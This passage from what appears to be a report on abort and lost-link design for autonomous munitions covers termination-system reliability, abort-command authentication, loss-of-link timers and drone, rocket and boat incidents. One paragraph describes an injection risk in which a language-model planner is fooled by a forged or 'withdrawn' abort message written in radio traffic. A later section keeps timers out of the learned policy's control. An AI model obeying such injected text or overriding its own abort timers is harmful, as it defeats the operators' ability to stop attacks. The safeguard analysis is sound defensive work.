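| Arrangement | Chance of a false termination | Chance of terminating after a real loss |
|---|---|---|
| One receiver | 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 |
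| Both must agree, no shared causes | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.998 |
| Both must agree, a tenth of errors shared | About 1 in 10,000 | 0.998 |
| Both must agree, all errors shared | 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 |

A second receiver loses most of its benefit if even a small fraction of its errors are shared with the first. If a tenth of the errors are shared, false terminations are a hundred times more frequent than they would be if the errors were independent. The second receiver does nothing to prevent false terminations if all the errors are shared.

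Shared causes of failure do more serious harm when the ground sends a command, because either receiver can carry it out and the command fails only if both miss it. If each receiver misses one order in 1,000 and they share a tenth of those failures, both miss about one in 10,000. If their failures were independent, both would miss one in a million. The rules about separate batteries and opposite sides of the vehicle exist to keep the shared fraction small.

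Having two copies of the same neural network vote on whether a munition should break off adds little protection, because an image that fools one fools the other. Networks trained on different data would do better, but it is hard to know how much better if their training images were similar. A radar altimeter or a simple timer is less sophisticated, but it fails for different reasons than a neural network does.

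### Starship and Rocket Lab

SpaceX's Starship rocket strayed from its planned path after launching from Texas on 20 April 2023. It carried an autonomous termination system, in which an onboard computer, instead of a safety officer, decides whether to destroy the rocket. The FAA (2023) stated in its letter closing the investigation that the system issued a destruct command and that Starship broke up only after an "unexpected delay".

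SpaceX said all the detonators had fired as expected, according to Aerospace America. Elon Musk, the company's head, said the rocket needed a much longer detonation cord, and that falling into the lower atmosphere had probably helped destroy the rocket. The company never made clear whether the explosives had any effect. SpaceX's final report listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system and changes to the rocket and launch pad.

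On this account, the decision, the command and the detonators all worked, and the problem was the charge itself. A normal pre-launch check would not have revealed this, because under RCC 319-25 crews test the system from end to end with a simulator in place of each detonator. The test shows that the firing energy arrives, but not that the vehicle will break up. Engineers have to establish that separately, by analysis and by testing charges on real structures.

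An abort requirement for a weapon should therefore specify the physical result, such as "the fuze is safe and the motor has stopped within half a second", rather than how quickly the system delivers the abort signal. The imagined munition dives at 80 metres per second, so a delay like Starship's would make the abort useless.

Rocket Lab's failure was a false termination. The company launched its first Electron rocket from New Zealand on 25 May 2017, and safety officials ended the flight four minutes later, at an altitude of 224 km. The rocket was working properly and on course for orbit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017). Its termination system shut down the engines as designed.

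SpaceNews published Rocket Lab's account of its two-month investigation, which covered more than 25,000 channels of data under FAA oversight. The cause was a "data loss time out" in a contractor's telemetry equipment. NBR's *Rocket Lab reveals result of investigation into first test launch* (2017) adds that the contractor had failed to switch on forward error correction, which sends extra data so that the receiving station can repair damaged messages. Without it, the equipment reported the rocket in the wrong position and then briefly lost contact.

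The officials followed their standard procedure, which was reasonable because a rocket that nobody can locate might be heading anywhere. But a second tracking source, with different equipment and a different contractor, would have shown them that the first was wrong. RCC 319-25 requires at least two independent sources when an onboard computer decides whether to terminate the flight.

The operator of an autonomous weapon also depends on data to decide when to abort. If the munition's reported position comes from the same learned system that steers it, an error in that system can send the munition to the wrong place while showing it in the right one. The operator would then see no reason to use the termination system, even if it worked. An ordinary satellite navigation receiver that reports directly to the operator would help, at least where its signal isn't jammed.

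### Lower standards for smaller hazards

A full termination system adds cost and weight, and some vehicles can't do enough damage to justify one. The FAA groups commercial rockets by their "conditional expected casualties", the average number of people outside controlled areas who would be killed or seriously hurt in a particular failure. The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), draft guidance published for comment in May, explains how to build a termination system for rockets in the middle group.

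| Expected casualties if the failure occurs | What the FAA requires |
|---|---|
| More than 0.01 | A highly reliable system, with the same 0.999 as RCC 319-25 |
| Between 0.001 and 0.01 | A reduced-reliability system, for which the draft sets 0.900 at 95% confidence |
| 0.001 or less | No flight safety system |

At the lower figure, a system may fail to stop up to 100 vehicles in 1,000, compared with one in 1,000 under the stricter rule. The operator must still keep the flight's total risk within the FAA's ordinary limits, including an average of no more than one casualty in 10,000 flights. The lower reliability is acceptable only because a failure would hurt fewer people.

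The FAA draft also has looser rules on timing and shared parts. Crews may run the end-to-end test up to 14 days before the first planned launch date, while the Range Commanders Council normally requires it within three days of flight. The termination system may depend on the rocket's other hardware if the operator shows that neither a shared cause nor any one or two faults could make the mission and the termination system fail together. This test is also useful for a weapon with a learned policy. If one computer runs both the policy and the abort, a single computer crash can send the munition astray and disable the abort, so the design fails even the looser standard. The draft does not cover the termination system's software, so a builder would need other guidance.

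Starship casts doubt on one of the draft's assumptions. The draft says that if a termination system cannot survive a violent failure, this is typically not a concern on a liquid-fuelled rocket, because the rocket breaks up anyway. Starship runs on liquid fuel, yet it held together for some time after its detonators had fired. The draft does ask operators to support the assumption with analysis, and that analysis matters a great deal for a large, strong vehicle.

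These rules may soon change. In November 2026 the FAA proposed three amendments on flight-abort limits and uncontrolled re-entry (Comoglio, *FAA Proposes Flight Abort and Reentry Changes to Part 450 Space Rules*, 2026). The amendments would change how operators show they have protected the public against accidents with several casualties, and the public can comment until 9 December (Jspace News, *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules*, 2026). A wider overhaul of launch licensing is due in 2027.

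The FAA does not regulate weapons, but its thresholds roughly indicate which standard the imagined munition would need. Suppose a stray munition lands at random and seriously injures everyone within 30 metres, an area of about 2,830 square metres. In a town with 3,000 people per square kilometre, the expected number of casualties is about 8.5, which is 850 times the threshold for a highly reliable system. The munition would exceed that threshold wherever more than about 3.5 people live per square kilometre, which includes most farmland. It could do without a termination system only below about 0.35 people per square kilometre, such as over empty desert or open sea.

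## Authenticating the abort command and deciding who holds it

Even a reliable termination system carries out any command that its receiver accepts, so an enemy who can imitate the abort command can bring down every munition an army launches. Blocking the command can keep a munition flying towards a target that the operator has cancelled.

Authentication checks that an abort command comes from someone entitled to send it and that nobody has altered or replayed it. It doesn't protect against blocking, because a receiver can't check a command that never arrives.

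Blocking the abort command is also easier than forging it. Suppose the operator of the imagined munition has a 10-watt transmitter 50 km away, and the enemy has a jammer 1 km from the munition. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so with similar antennas the jammer needs only 10 ÷ 2,500 watts, or 4 milliwatts, to match the operator's signal. The Range Commanders Council requires termination receivers to keep working when an interfering signal has less than 80% of the real signal's power, and a jammer this close can easily exceed that. Better cryptography won't prevent jamming, so the outcome depends on what the munition does when it loses its link.

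Authentication can also cause an abort to fail, because a receiver that rejects forged commands will reject a genuine one if the sender has the wrong key or an outdated code.

### From tones to encrypted messages

The simplest termination receivers detect audio tones on a radio signal, and each command is a pair of tones. To terminate a flight, the safety officer sends the "arm" pair and then replaces one of its tones to form the "terminate" pair. In the council's example for five vehicles, the "terminate" pair is the same for all five, and the "arm" pairs differ by only one tone. Noise is unlikely to produce the right sequence, but the tones contain no secret, so the receiver can't distinguish a safety officer's command from anyone else's.

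For large rockets and the Space Shuttle, ranges used "high-alphabet" receivers, which respond to a pattern of eleven characters made of tones. The NASA presentation *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) describes the receivers as secure but not encrypted. The pattern is hard to guess, but someone who recorded it could send it again unless the crew had changed it.

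Accidents led the ranges to look for a better flight termination system. In March 1999, a false termination ended the flight of a Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone. NASA's inspector general then recommended looking for a cheap, light way to secure termination links. In November 2001, the Strategic Target System, a target rocket, had the same kind of failure. By April 2002, the design of the Enhanced Flight Termination System had been chosen in a study for the Range Commanders Council.

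In this system, the safety officer's panel sends the command to an encoder, which turns it into a digital message with error-correction data. A separate unit encrypts the message with Triple DES, which applies an older cipher three times. The receiver on the vehicle decrypts the message and checks that it names the right range, transmitter and vehicle before accepting the command. Even without an enemy, these address checks keep a genuine command meant for one vehicle from ending the flight of another. The receiver also reports how far each message got through the checks, so the crew can tell a weak signal from a wrong address.

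Encryption adds little delay. The receiver must lock on to a new signal within 100 milliseconds and act within one millisecond of receiving a complete command. Each message frame lasts 20 milliseconds, and the diving munition would travel 1.6 metres in that time.

The system first flew operationally on 9 July 2010, on the Global Observer drone, more than eleven years after the Global Hawk accident. By March 2011, Tow had counted about 80 ground tests and flights without a failure. Eighty successes alone demonstrate only about 96% reliability at 95% confidence, less than the 99.9% that ranges require, so the argument that the system is reliable enough depends mainly on its design and component tests.

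RCC 319-25 dropped its sections on high-alphabet receivers but still covers plain tone receivers. Tone receivers may be adequate on a closed range, but a weapon that has to fly near an enemy's transmitters needs more protection. Honeywell's *EFTR80-1*, a receiver for missiles, drones and targets, uses Triple DES, which NIST, the US standards agency, disallowed for encrypting new data after 2023. An army may store a munition for decades, so the buyer should require a cipher that engineers can replace without rebuilding the receiver.

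### Tags, counters and keys

A message authentication code proves who sent a message, whereas encryption alone only hides the content. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender puts the message and the key through a mathematical function that produces a short string of bits, called a tag, and sends the tag with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and accepts the message only if the two tags match. Changing even one bit of the message changes the tag unpredictably, so someone without the key can only guess the tag.

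A recorded message still has a valid tag, so an attacker could replay it. To prevent this, the sender numbers each message and includes the number in the tag calculation, and the receiver accepts only numbers higher than the last one it accepted. The counter must last for the munition's whole flight, which can be six hours. If the operator's station sends ten messages a second to keep the link alive, a 16-bit counter runs out after 65,536 messages, or about 1 hour 49 minutes. A 32-bit counter lasts more than 13 years at the same rate.

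The receiver must also keep the last number through a power failure, or old recordings will work again after a restart. If a backup ground station's counter is behind, the munition will reject that station's genuine aborts as old. The simplest solution is to give each station its own key and counter.

Even if messages are numbered, an enemy could jam an abort near the munition while recording it near the transmitter, then replay it during a later attack. The munition will accept the recording if no later message has got through, because it has never received that number. Each order should therefore name the attack it applies to and expire after a short time. These limits matter even more for a go order, which might otherwise take effect after the target has left and a bus has parked in its place.

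Crews have to load the keys before the flight. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), US doctrine for air attacks near friendly troops, tells units to check beforehand that their clocks agree and that cryptographic material is loaded and current. The Range Commanders Council requires an enhanced receiver to keep loaded data for at least 180 days without power. In a munition, keeping the data that way could let an enemy who finds a dud extract its key.

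If 1,000 munitions share one key, a single dud could expose the key to all of them. Separate keys limit the damage to one munition, but stopping all of them then takes 1,000 messages. An army can use separate keys for ordinary orders and a group key, changed for each mission, to stop all the munitions at once.

An army can also lose its own copy of a key, and then it can't stop the munition. It needs spare copies in more than one place, although each spare adds a risk of theft. Before launch, the crew should send the munition a test message and keep it on the ground if it doesn't accept the key.

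### How long the tag should be

A 32-bit tag has about 4.29 billion possible values. An attacker who sends ten guesses a second for an hour makes 36,000 attempts, so the chance of forging a command in that hour is about 8 in a million. An attacker who kept this up would succeed about once every 119,000 hours.

For a weapon that relies on a radio abort, a longer tag is a better defence against guessing than a limit on wrong guesses. Frankel's proposal for nuclear missiles has the receiver stop listening after a certain number of wrong guesses, but that would be a mistake here because an enemy could send wrong guesses on purpose to lock out the operator.

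Longer tags take longer to send but need almost no extra computing, because the usual functions already produce 128 bits or more and designers shorten the output. The table assumes a weak link that carries 100 bits a second and corrupts one bit in 1,000, with 32 bits of command and counter before the tag. The last row is for a digital signature. With a signature, the munition stores only a key for checking messages, so an enemy who captures the munition can't use that key to forge messages.

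| Length of tag | Chance of forgery after 36,000 guesses | Time to send the message | Distance covered in the dive | Chance the message arrives damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 8 in a million | 0.64 seconds | 51 metres | 6% |
| 64 bits | 2 in a million billion | 0.96 seconds | 77 metres | 9% |
| 128 bits | Negligible | 1.6 seconds | 128 metres | 15% |
| 512-bit signature | Negligible | 5.4 seconds | 435 metres | 42% |

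The munition needs 1.1 seconds to pull out of its dive. With a 32-bit tag, the operator must start sending the abort at least 1.7 seconds before impact, and with a 128-bit tag at least 2.7 seconds before. If the message arrives damaged, the operator's station has to send it again. Error-correcting data makes resending less likely but lengthens the message.

A slow link also slows the attacker, who at 100 bits a second could send fewer than two guesses a second. A 32-bit tag is therefore safer here than it appears in the table, and is probably the right choice for an abort during the dive. On a link that carries 10,000 bits a second, a 128-bit tag takes less than 10 milliseconds longer to send than a 32-bit one, so there's little reason to use the shorter tag.

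### Abort calls in close air support

When pilots attack targets near friendly troops, a controller, usually on the ground, directs them to the target. The controller can abort one aircraft's attack or the whole attack, for instance when the smoke meant to mark the target lands in the wrong place.

Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes two ways to call off an air attack. If aborts are "in the clear", any participant can say "abort" three times and the attacking aircraft breaks off. Otherwise the participants agree on a code, which the mission's written instructions often specify. The check-in briefing in the U.S. Marine Corps' *NATO Close Air Support Formats* has separate lines for authentication and the abort code. A pilot and controller can therefore authenticate each other at the start and don't have to repeat the process in the last seconds of an attack.

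Accepting an abort command without authentication makes sense when a false command would do little harm. An aircraft that breaks off an attack can usually return within minutes, but one that continues when it should have stopped may kill the controller. Requiring a code adds to that risk because a soldier under fire may forget it.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 attacks need stopping and that requiring a code blocks 2% of genuine stop commands. The code then causes one wrong attack. If a wrong attack is 50 times as bad as losing a valid one, a channel that requires no code does less harm as long as the enemy forges stop commands in fewer than 50 of the 950 valid attacks, or about 5%. An enemy who rarely finds the right frequency will stay below that rate, but one with an automatic transmitter could forge a stop command in nearly every attack.

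A munition could keep some of the benefit of accepting unauthenticated stop commands by treating them as temporary recalls. It would break off its attack and circle, and would need an authenticated order to attack again. An enemy could keep it circling until it ran out of fuel by repeating the stop command, so the operator should be able to send an authenticated command that makes the munition ignore unauthenticated stops.

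A weapon should require authentication for a stop command when a false stop would be dangerous. A forged stop sent to a gun defending a warship could let a missile through, and one that terminated a large drone's flight over a town would drop the wreck on the people below. A general stop that reaches hundreds of munitions at once also needs authentication, since a single forgery could defeat an entire attack. No munition should carry out an irreversible termination on an unauthenticated order.

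If a planner built on a language model reads radio traffic as text, an enemy may be able to trigger an abort just by writing a convincing abort message, or override a real one by convincingly claiming that the operator has withdrawn it. Ordinary code should check the message's authentication tag and, if it is valid, cancel the task before the planner reads anything.

### Who should hold the power to stop

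Authentication can show which key someone used to send an abort command, but the army still has to decide who gets a key. Nobody in combat is as independent as the safety staff on a test range, and the people with the best reasons to stop an attack may be in different places.

If the operator, a commander and troops near the target can each stop the attack, a needed abort is less likely to be missed, because only one of them has to act in time. The operator can usually act fastest but sees only what the munition's camera shows. A commander may know about a ceasefire that began two minutes ago, and troops near the target may be the first to notice a bus approaching.

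Issuing more abort devices also gives the enemy more keys to steal. If each device has a 1% chance of falling into enemy hands during a campaign, the chance of losing at least one is about 5% with five devices and 39% with fifty. The army can limit the damage by giving different people different powers. A soldier's device might work only until the mission ends and only make munitions within two kilometres break off and circle, while the operator and commander could also order them to terminate. If each person has a separate key, the army can cancel a stolen one without affecting the others and can check afterwards who stopped an attack.

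Deciding whether to give an ally a key is harder. A country whose troops are near the target, or whose airspace the munition crosses, has a good reason to want a veto. But its interests may change during a war, and a key gives it influence over every attack the key covers. Instead of holding a key, the ally could have a liaison officer in the control room who asks the operator to stop the attack. This takes a few seconds longer and depends on the operator agreeing, so it may not satisfy an ally whose soldiers are at risk.

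### Suppliers and the Anthropic dispute

A company that supplies a learned model may be able to affect a weapon without holding an abort key, either by changing the model's behaviour through an update or by cutting off the service if the model runs on the company's computers. A planner on the ground is more exposed to this than the munition, which carries its model on board.

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed about how much say a supplier should have over the military's use of its model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

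On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The court upheld the conclusion that continued integration of Claude posed a national-security risk (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The Pentagon mainly argues that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations (Eastman, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*).

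Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the secretary did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic also says the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

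A federal court in California had ruled the other way in August on a parallel label, finding it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The two labels rest on different laws, so both rulings can stand for now, although Anthropic argues that they conflict. On 20 November, with the petition still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

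Anthropic wanted to restrict what the military could use Claude for, which is different from having the power to stop a weapon in flight. A supplier should not have that power. The military can prevent a supplier from having it by running a fixed copy of the model on its own hardware, testing and approving each update itself, and keeping all the abort keys.

A supplier that discovers a dangerous fault, such as a network that labels a certain type of bus as a truck, can warn the army, which can then send a general stop. The best argument for giving the supplier its own key is that it may be the first to discover such a fault, but the key would make a difference mainly if the army ignored the warning. In that case, a private company would be overruling a military commander in the middle of an operation. The enemy would also have another place to steal a key that works on every munition the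 company has equipped.

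## Setting what the weapon does when the link is lost

A jammer can block an abort message even if the message is encrypted. Before launch, the crew therefore has to program the munition with an action to take when messages stop arriving and a time to wait before taking it. Nobody can correct either setting once the link is lost.

### What the munition can do without a link

The simplest option is for the weapon to continue its mission. Jamming the link then won't stop the attack, so a military might choose this option against warships at sea or tanks in open country. But operators can't abort the attack after the link is lost. An enemy who spots the munition can jam its link and drive the target away, leaving the munition to search a road where it may mistake a bus for the target.

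A narrower rule lets the munition continue only against a target the operator has already approved. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 set a similar requirement for semi-autonomous weapons. This rule protects everything the operator never approved, but an approval can quickly become out of date. A truck moving at 15 metres a second is 900 metres away after a minute, and the munition's own software then has to work out which truck the operator meant. The enemy can make a mistake more likely by jamming the link and parking another vehicle where the truck was. An approval should therefore cover only a small area and, like any go order, expire quickly.

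Loitering, or circling until the link comes back, is the natural response to a short interruption because it uses only fuel and keeps the other options open. It may achieve nothing against a jammer, because the enemy only has to keep transmitting until the fuel runs low, and in the meantime gunners have a target on a predictable path. The munition should at least fly back to where it last had good reception before it starts circling.

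Returning home saves the munition and takes the warhead away from people near the target. It also gives the enemy an easy defence, since one jamming transmitter can send a whole salvo back. Someone may follow the munition to its crew, or fake satellite navigation signals so that it comes down somewhere else.

If the munition is too far from home to return, it can land. That avoids an explosion but leaves a warhead, a radio with its keys and a trained model for whoever gets there first. An enemy who knows this can jam munitions to collect them.

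Disarming prevents the explosion but not the crash, so it works best together with landing or returning. Treaty rules have long required something similar of drifting mines and of torpedoes that miss their targets. But if losing the link triggers disarming, a jammer can turn every munition into a dud.

Self-destruction keeps the enemy from capturing the keys and the model, but it drops fragments on whatever is below, and a jammer crew that knows the timer setting can choose where. With a 30-second timer and a speed of 40 metres a second, the munition explodes 1.2 km beyond the point where the jamming starts, which could be above the trenches of the army that launched it.

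### How long to wait

A loss-of-link timer starts at the last valid message and resets when another arrives. The Range Commanders Council sets no standard length and tells designers to base it on the vehicle's performance, which here mostly means speed. A munition flying at 50 metres a second, slightly faster than the imagined one, travels 6 km before a 120-second timer runs out. If it can turn, it may be anywhere in an area of 113 square kilometres by then.

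The longest safe timer depends on what is nearby. Suppose a munition flies at 50 metres per second and the nearest village is 2 km away. The munition's position may be wrong by 200 metres, and it needs another 200 metres to turn away. That leaves 1,600 metres, so the timer can't be longer than 32 seconds.

The shortest practical timer depends on the link. Suppose hills and banked turns interrupt it 20 times an hour, for ten seconds on average, and short gaps are much more common than long ones. If the lengths follow an exponential distribution, the share of gaps that outlast a timer of *T* seconds is *e* to the power −*T*/10. A six-hour flight has 120 gaps, which gives these results:

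| Timer | Distance flown at 50 m/s | Gaps per flight that outlast the timer | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5 km | 44 | Almost certain |
| 30 seconds | 1.5 km | 6 | Over 99% |
| 60 seconds | 3 km | 0.3 | 26% |
| 90 seconds | 4.5 km | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| 120 seconds | 6 km | 0.0007 | Under 0.1% |

The 32-second timer that protects the village would therefore run out about five times per flight even without enemy involvement. If the munitions destroyed themselves when it ran out, hardly any would finish a full flight. If they only turned back towards better reception, the army would lose a few minutes each time.

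Using more than one timer eases the conflict. After five seconds without a signal, the munition might lose permission to start an attack. After 30 seconds, it would turn back to where the link last worked and circle there. After ten minutes, it would go home or, if it lacked the fuel, disarm and come down on empty ground the crew chose beforehand. The irreversible step can wait this long because the munition has already turned away from the village.

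The dive needs a much shorter timer. The imagined munition dives for 12.5 seconds and must start pulling out at least 1.1 seconds before impact. If the link is equally likely to fail at any moment of the dive, a two-second timer starts the pull-out early enough in 75% of cases, a five-second timer in 51% and a ten-second timer in 11%.

The receiver should also measure how many messages get through and treat the link as lost when too few do. On the encrypted receivers that ranges use, a single valid command resets the timer, so a badly jammed link can count as working and still be nearly useless. Suppose the operator's station sends ten messages a second and 99% of them are lost independently of one another. The chance that every message fails for 120 seconds is about six in a million, so the timer will almost never run out. Yet if the operator starts sending an abort as the dive begins and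 repeats it ten times a second, there is a 32% chance that none arrives in time.

The Range Commanders Council accepts false terminations from a fail-safe only if the vehicle's owner has worked out, among other things, the probability of one occurring. An army would need the same figure for its munition, and can get it only by flying the munition in the kind of terrain and jamming it expects to meet.

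### Aircraft that didn't follow the plan

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off, according to FlightGlobal (2010). The helicopter was then supposed to return to base, but it veered northwest. A Navy captain quoted in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) said it flew 23 miles (37 km) into restricted airspace near Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* places the helicopter about 40 miles from the city. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station.

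The Navy blamed a software anomaly that allowed the helicopter to deviate from its programmed procedures, and The Register reports that a user's action also contributed. The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours by then, but the link was presumably working for most of that time, so those hours gave little evidence about whether the lost-link code worked.

A return also requires a working aircraft. On 20 April 2009, a Predator drone carrying a Hellfire missile lost contact during a mission over Afghanistan and didn't come back. The military recovered the wreckage the next day, downwind of the drone's last reported position, according to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B accident report*. Another Predator lost its link on 13 May, and nobody had found its crash site when the U.S. Air Force published *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009).

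That September the Air Force had to shoot down one of its own drones. The crew of an MQ-9 Reaper lost control of it during a combat mission, and it stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace. According to U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), a manned aircraft brought it down in a remote part of the north, where it hit a mountainside with no reported harm to civilians. According to leaked Pentagon documents reported by The New York Times and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), the drone was armed, and an F-15E fired a missile at it as a last resort after the crew had tried repeatedly to regain control.

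This abort came from outside the weapon, and it depended on a fighter within reach and empty mountains below. NATO was less successful on the night of 10–11 November 2026. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia. One flew from Belarus into Lithuania, crossed briefly into Poland, returned and went on to Latvia. According to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026), NATO jets found it near Kaunas but held their fire because it was over an urban area. They later tried twice to destroy it and failed, and the remains of one missile landed in a rural district. Officials didn't yet know what type of drone it was, though one thought that night's Ukrainian attack might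 have involved some disruption to it. An army that plans to shoot down its own lost munitions should expect some of them to be over towns.

Restoring the link can also cause an accident. On 22 August 2023 an MQ-9 touched down at Kanoya Air Base in Japan, and its pilot pulled the throttle lever back to idle. Three seconds later the link failed. The lost-link program applied full power and the aircraft took off again, as designed. Six seconds after lift-off the link returned, control passed automatically to the pilot, and the engine dropped to idle because the lever was still at idle. The aircraft stalled and crashed, at a cost of $21.5 million. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* blames the loss of the link and the crew's failure to match the lever to what the aircraft was doing.

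Better training would help, and so would changing how control returns to the operator. A munition that regains its link should stay in its fallback mode until the operator deliberately takes control, and it should need a new go order before it attacks anything. Otherwise it may resume an attack that made sense ten minutes earlier but no longer does.

The same program caused a worse loss in Kuwait in September 2020. Another US crew used the wrong frequency and cut the link to an MQ-9 that was rolling along the runway after landing. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*, the aircraft began to turn, tried to take off and ran onto rough ground, causing about $42 million in damage. A fallback has to suit the phase of flight, because climbing away is sensible for an aircraft about to touch down but dangerous for one that has already left the centre of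 the runway.

### Boats that stopped in the wrong place

Stopping can be unsafe, even for a boat. In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when boats running Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril, rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen stopped. The idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them ashore, finishing at nine the next morning.

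The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. In a follow-up report, however, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected immediately, according to the Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. In a company post that Reuters quoted, Anduril defended failures in testing, including failures of Lattice, as an essential part of development.

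In July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat struck its side and vaulted over the deck, Reuters reported. Video shows the moving boat approaching at high speed, according to The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025).

A stopped boat is safe only if other vessels can detect and avoid it, so its fallback should switch on lights and a beacon that work without the main computer. Other drones also need a way to keep clear of it. Airborne munitions may also collide if one jammer cuts the links to thirty of them and they all fly back to circle the same point, so the crew should assign each one a different altitude.

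On 23 June 2025, an accident happened while the drone boat's link was working. A support boat was towing the drone out of a Californian harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water. The Navy told DefenseScoop that the drone had received an "inadvertent command" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

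Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), reports that an operator on the dock had accidentally switched off the safety lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. The software required the boat to stay 80 metres from every other object, so the boat tried to speed away from the one it was tied to. The captain could not take control. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who was not seriously injured, and the drone boats later got a physical button to block such commands.

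A munition that has landed after losing its link needs similar protection. If a radio message can arm it again, an operator could do so by mistake while soldiers are collecting it. A pin or switch on the munition would let the soldiers make it safe by hand.

### Why jamming in Ukraine favours onboard guidance

According to CSIS, drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Most still need a continuous link to an operator, and when jamming, terrain or distance cuts that link, most fall or drift off course.

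The link is usually weakest near the target, where the operator is far away and the defender's jammer is close. Suppose an operator with a 10-watt transmitter is 20 km from the target, and the defender has a 1-watt jammer beside the target. With similar antennas, the two signals are equally strong at a point 4.8 km from the target. The imagined munition cruises at 40 metres a second, so it spends the last two minutes of its approach out of contact. Trees and buildings can block the signal during the dive even without a jammer.

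With onboard terminal guidance, the operator marks a target while the link still works, and software then follows it in the camera image and steers towards it. CSIS describes Russia's V2U drone in one place as the closest anyone has come to full autonomy and in another as fully autonomous. The evidence is better for the narrower aids already in routine use than for drones that search for targets entirely on their own.

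Terminal guidance lets a munition finish its attack after the link is lost, but the operator still cannot abort it. In this example, a munition that broke off after 30 seconds without a link would never reach the target, so an army facing such jamming has a strong reason to lengthen the timer or remove it. The operator then cannot stop the attack at any point in the final approach, when a bus is most likely to matter.

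A relay drone or an optical fibre can let the operator abort later in the flight. A relay drone 6 km short of the target could still receive the operator's signal and repeat it at 10 watts. The munition would then lose the link 1.4 km from the target and fly without contact for 36 seconds instead of two minutes. An optical fibre that unspools behind the munition can carry an abort command almost until impact, and radio jammers cannot block it, but it limits the range and can snag or break.

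Jamming can also stop the fallback from working, because a munition usually needs satellite navigation to return. Ukrainian personnel found that Anduril's Ghost, a reconnaissance drone, struggled when Russian forces jammed satellite navigation, according to reporting that The Daily Upside summarises. Anduril's spokesperson told Reuters that the failures the agency had documented were isolated examples among hundreds of tests.

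Without satellite navigation, a simple autopilot can hold a compass heading for a set time. A 20 km flight home takes the imagined munition 500 seconds, and an uncorrected crosswind of 5 metres a second would push it 2.5 km off course. It could reach friendly territory but probably not a particular field. The crew can plan for this by setting it to return only as far as the nearest area with good reception, where an operator can guide it down.

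### Keeping the timer and fallback out of the model

A munition can also navigate by camera, using a trained network to compare the ground below with stored images. After heavy snow or shelling, one village can resemble another, and the network may give a position several kilometres off. A rule that sends the munition home when it crosses a boundary won't trigger if the reported position is still inside it. If a model also detects link or engine faults, a similar error can delay the fallback or start it unnecessarily.

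The timer should therefore be a simple counter in the radio receiver, with its own clock and power. Only a new, authenticated message should reset it, and the learned policy should be unable to pause or extend it. The timer doesn't need to know the munition's position, so it works even if the model's position estimate is wrong. If the munition flies at 40 metres a second with a tailwind of 10, a 30-second timer limits it to 1.5 km of uncommanded travel.

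The fallback action should be equally simple. An ordinary autopilot with a compass, a gyroscope and a pressure altimeter can turn the munition round and hold its height. If that fails too, a circuit can make the fuze safe without using position data or camera images. Disarming is therefore a good last resort when the model's output is wrong, although the munition will still crash and could cause damage.

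An army that relies on terminal guidance under jamming will object that this timer cancels its attacks. The army can instead keep the fuze armed for a fixed period after the last valid message, then have the same independent counter make it safe. In the jamming example, the period has to be at least two minutes, during which a mistaken munition could strike anywhere within 4.8 km, an area of about 72 square kilometres. With the relay drone, 36 seconds is enough, which reduces the area to about 6.5 square kilometres.

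## Giving operators enough time to abort

Even with a working radio link, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop the attack and send the order while the munition can still break off.

### The time budget

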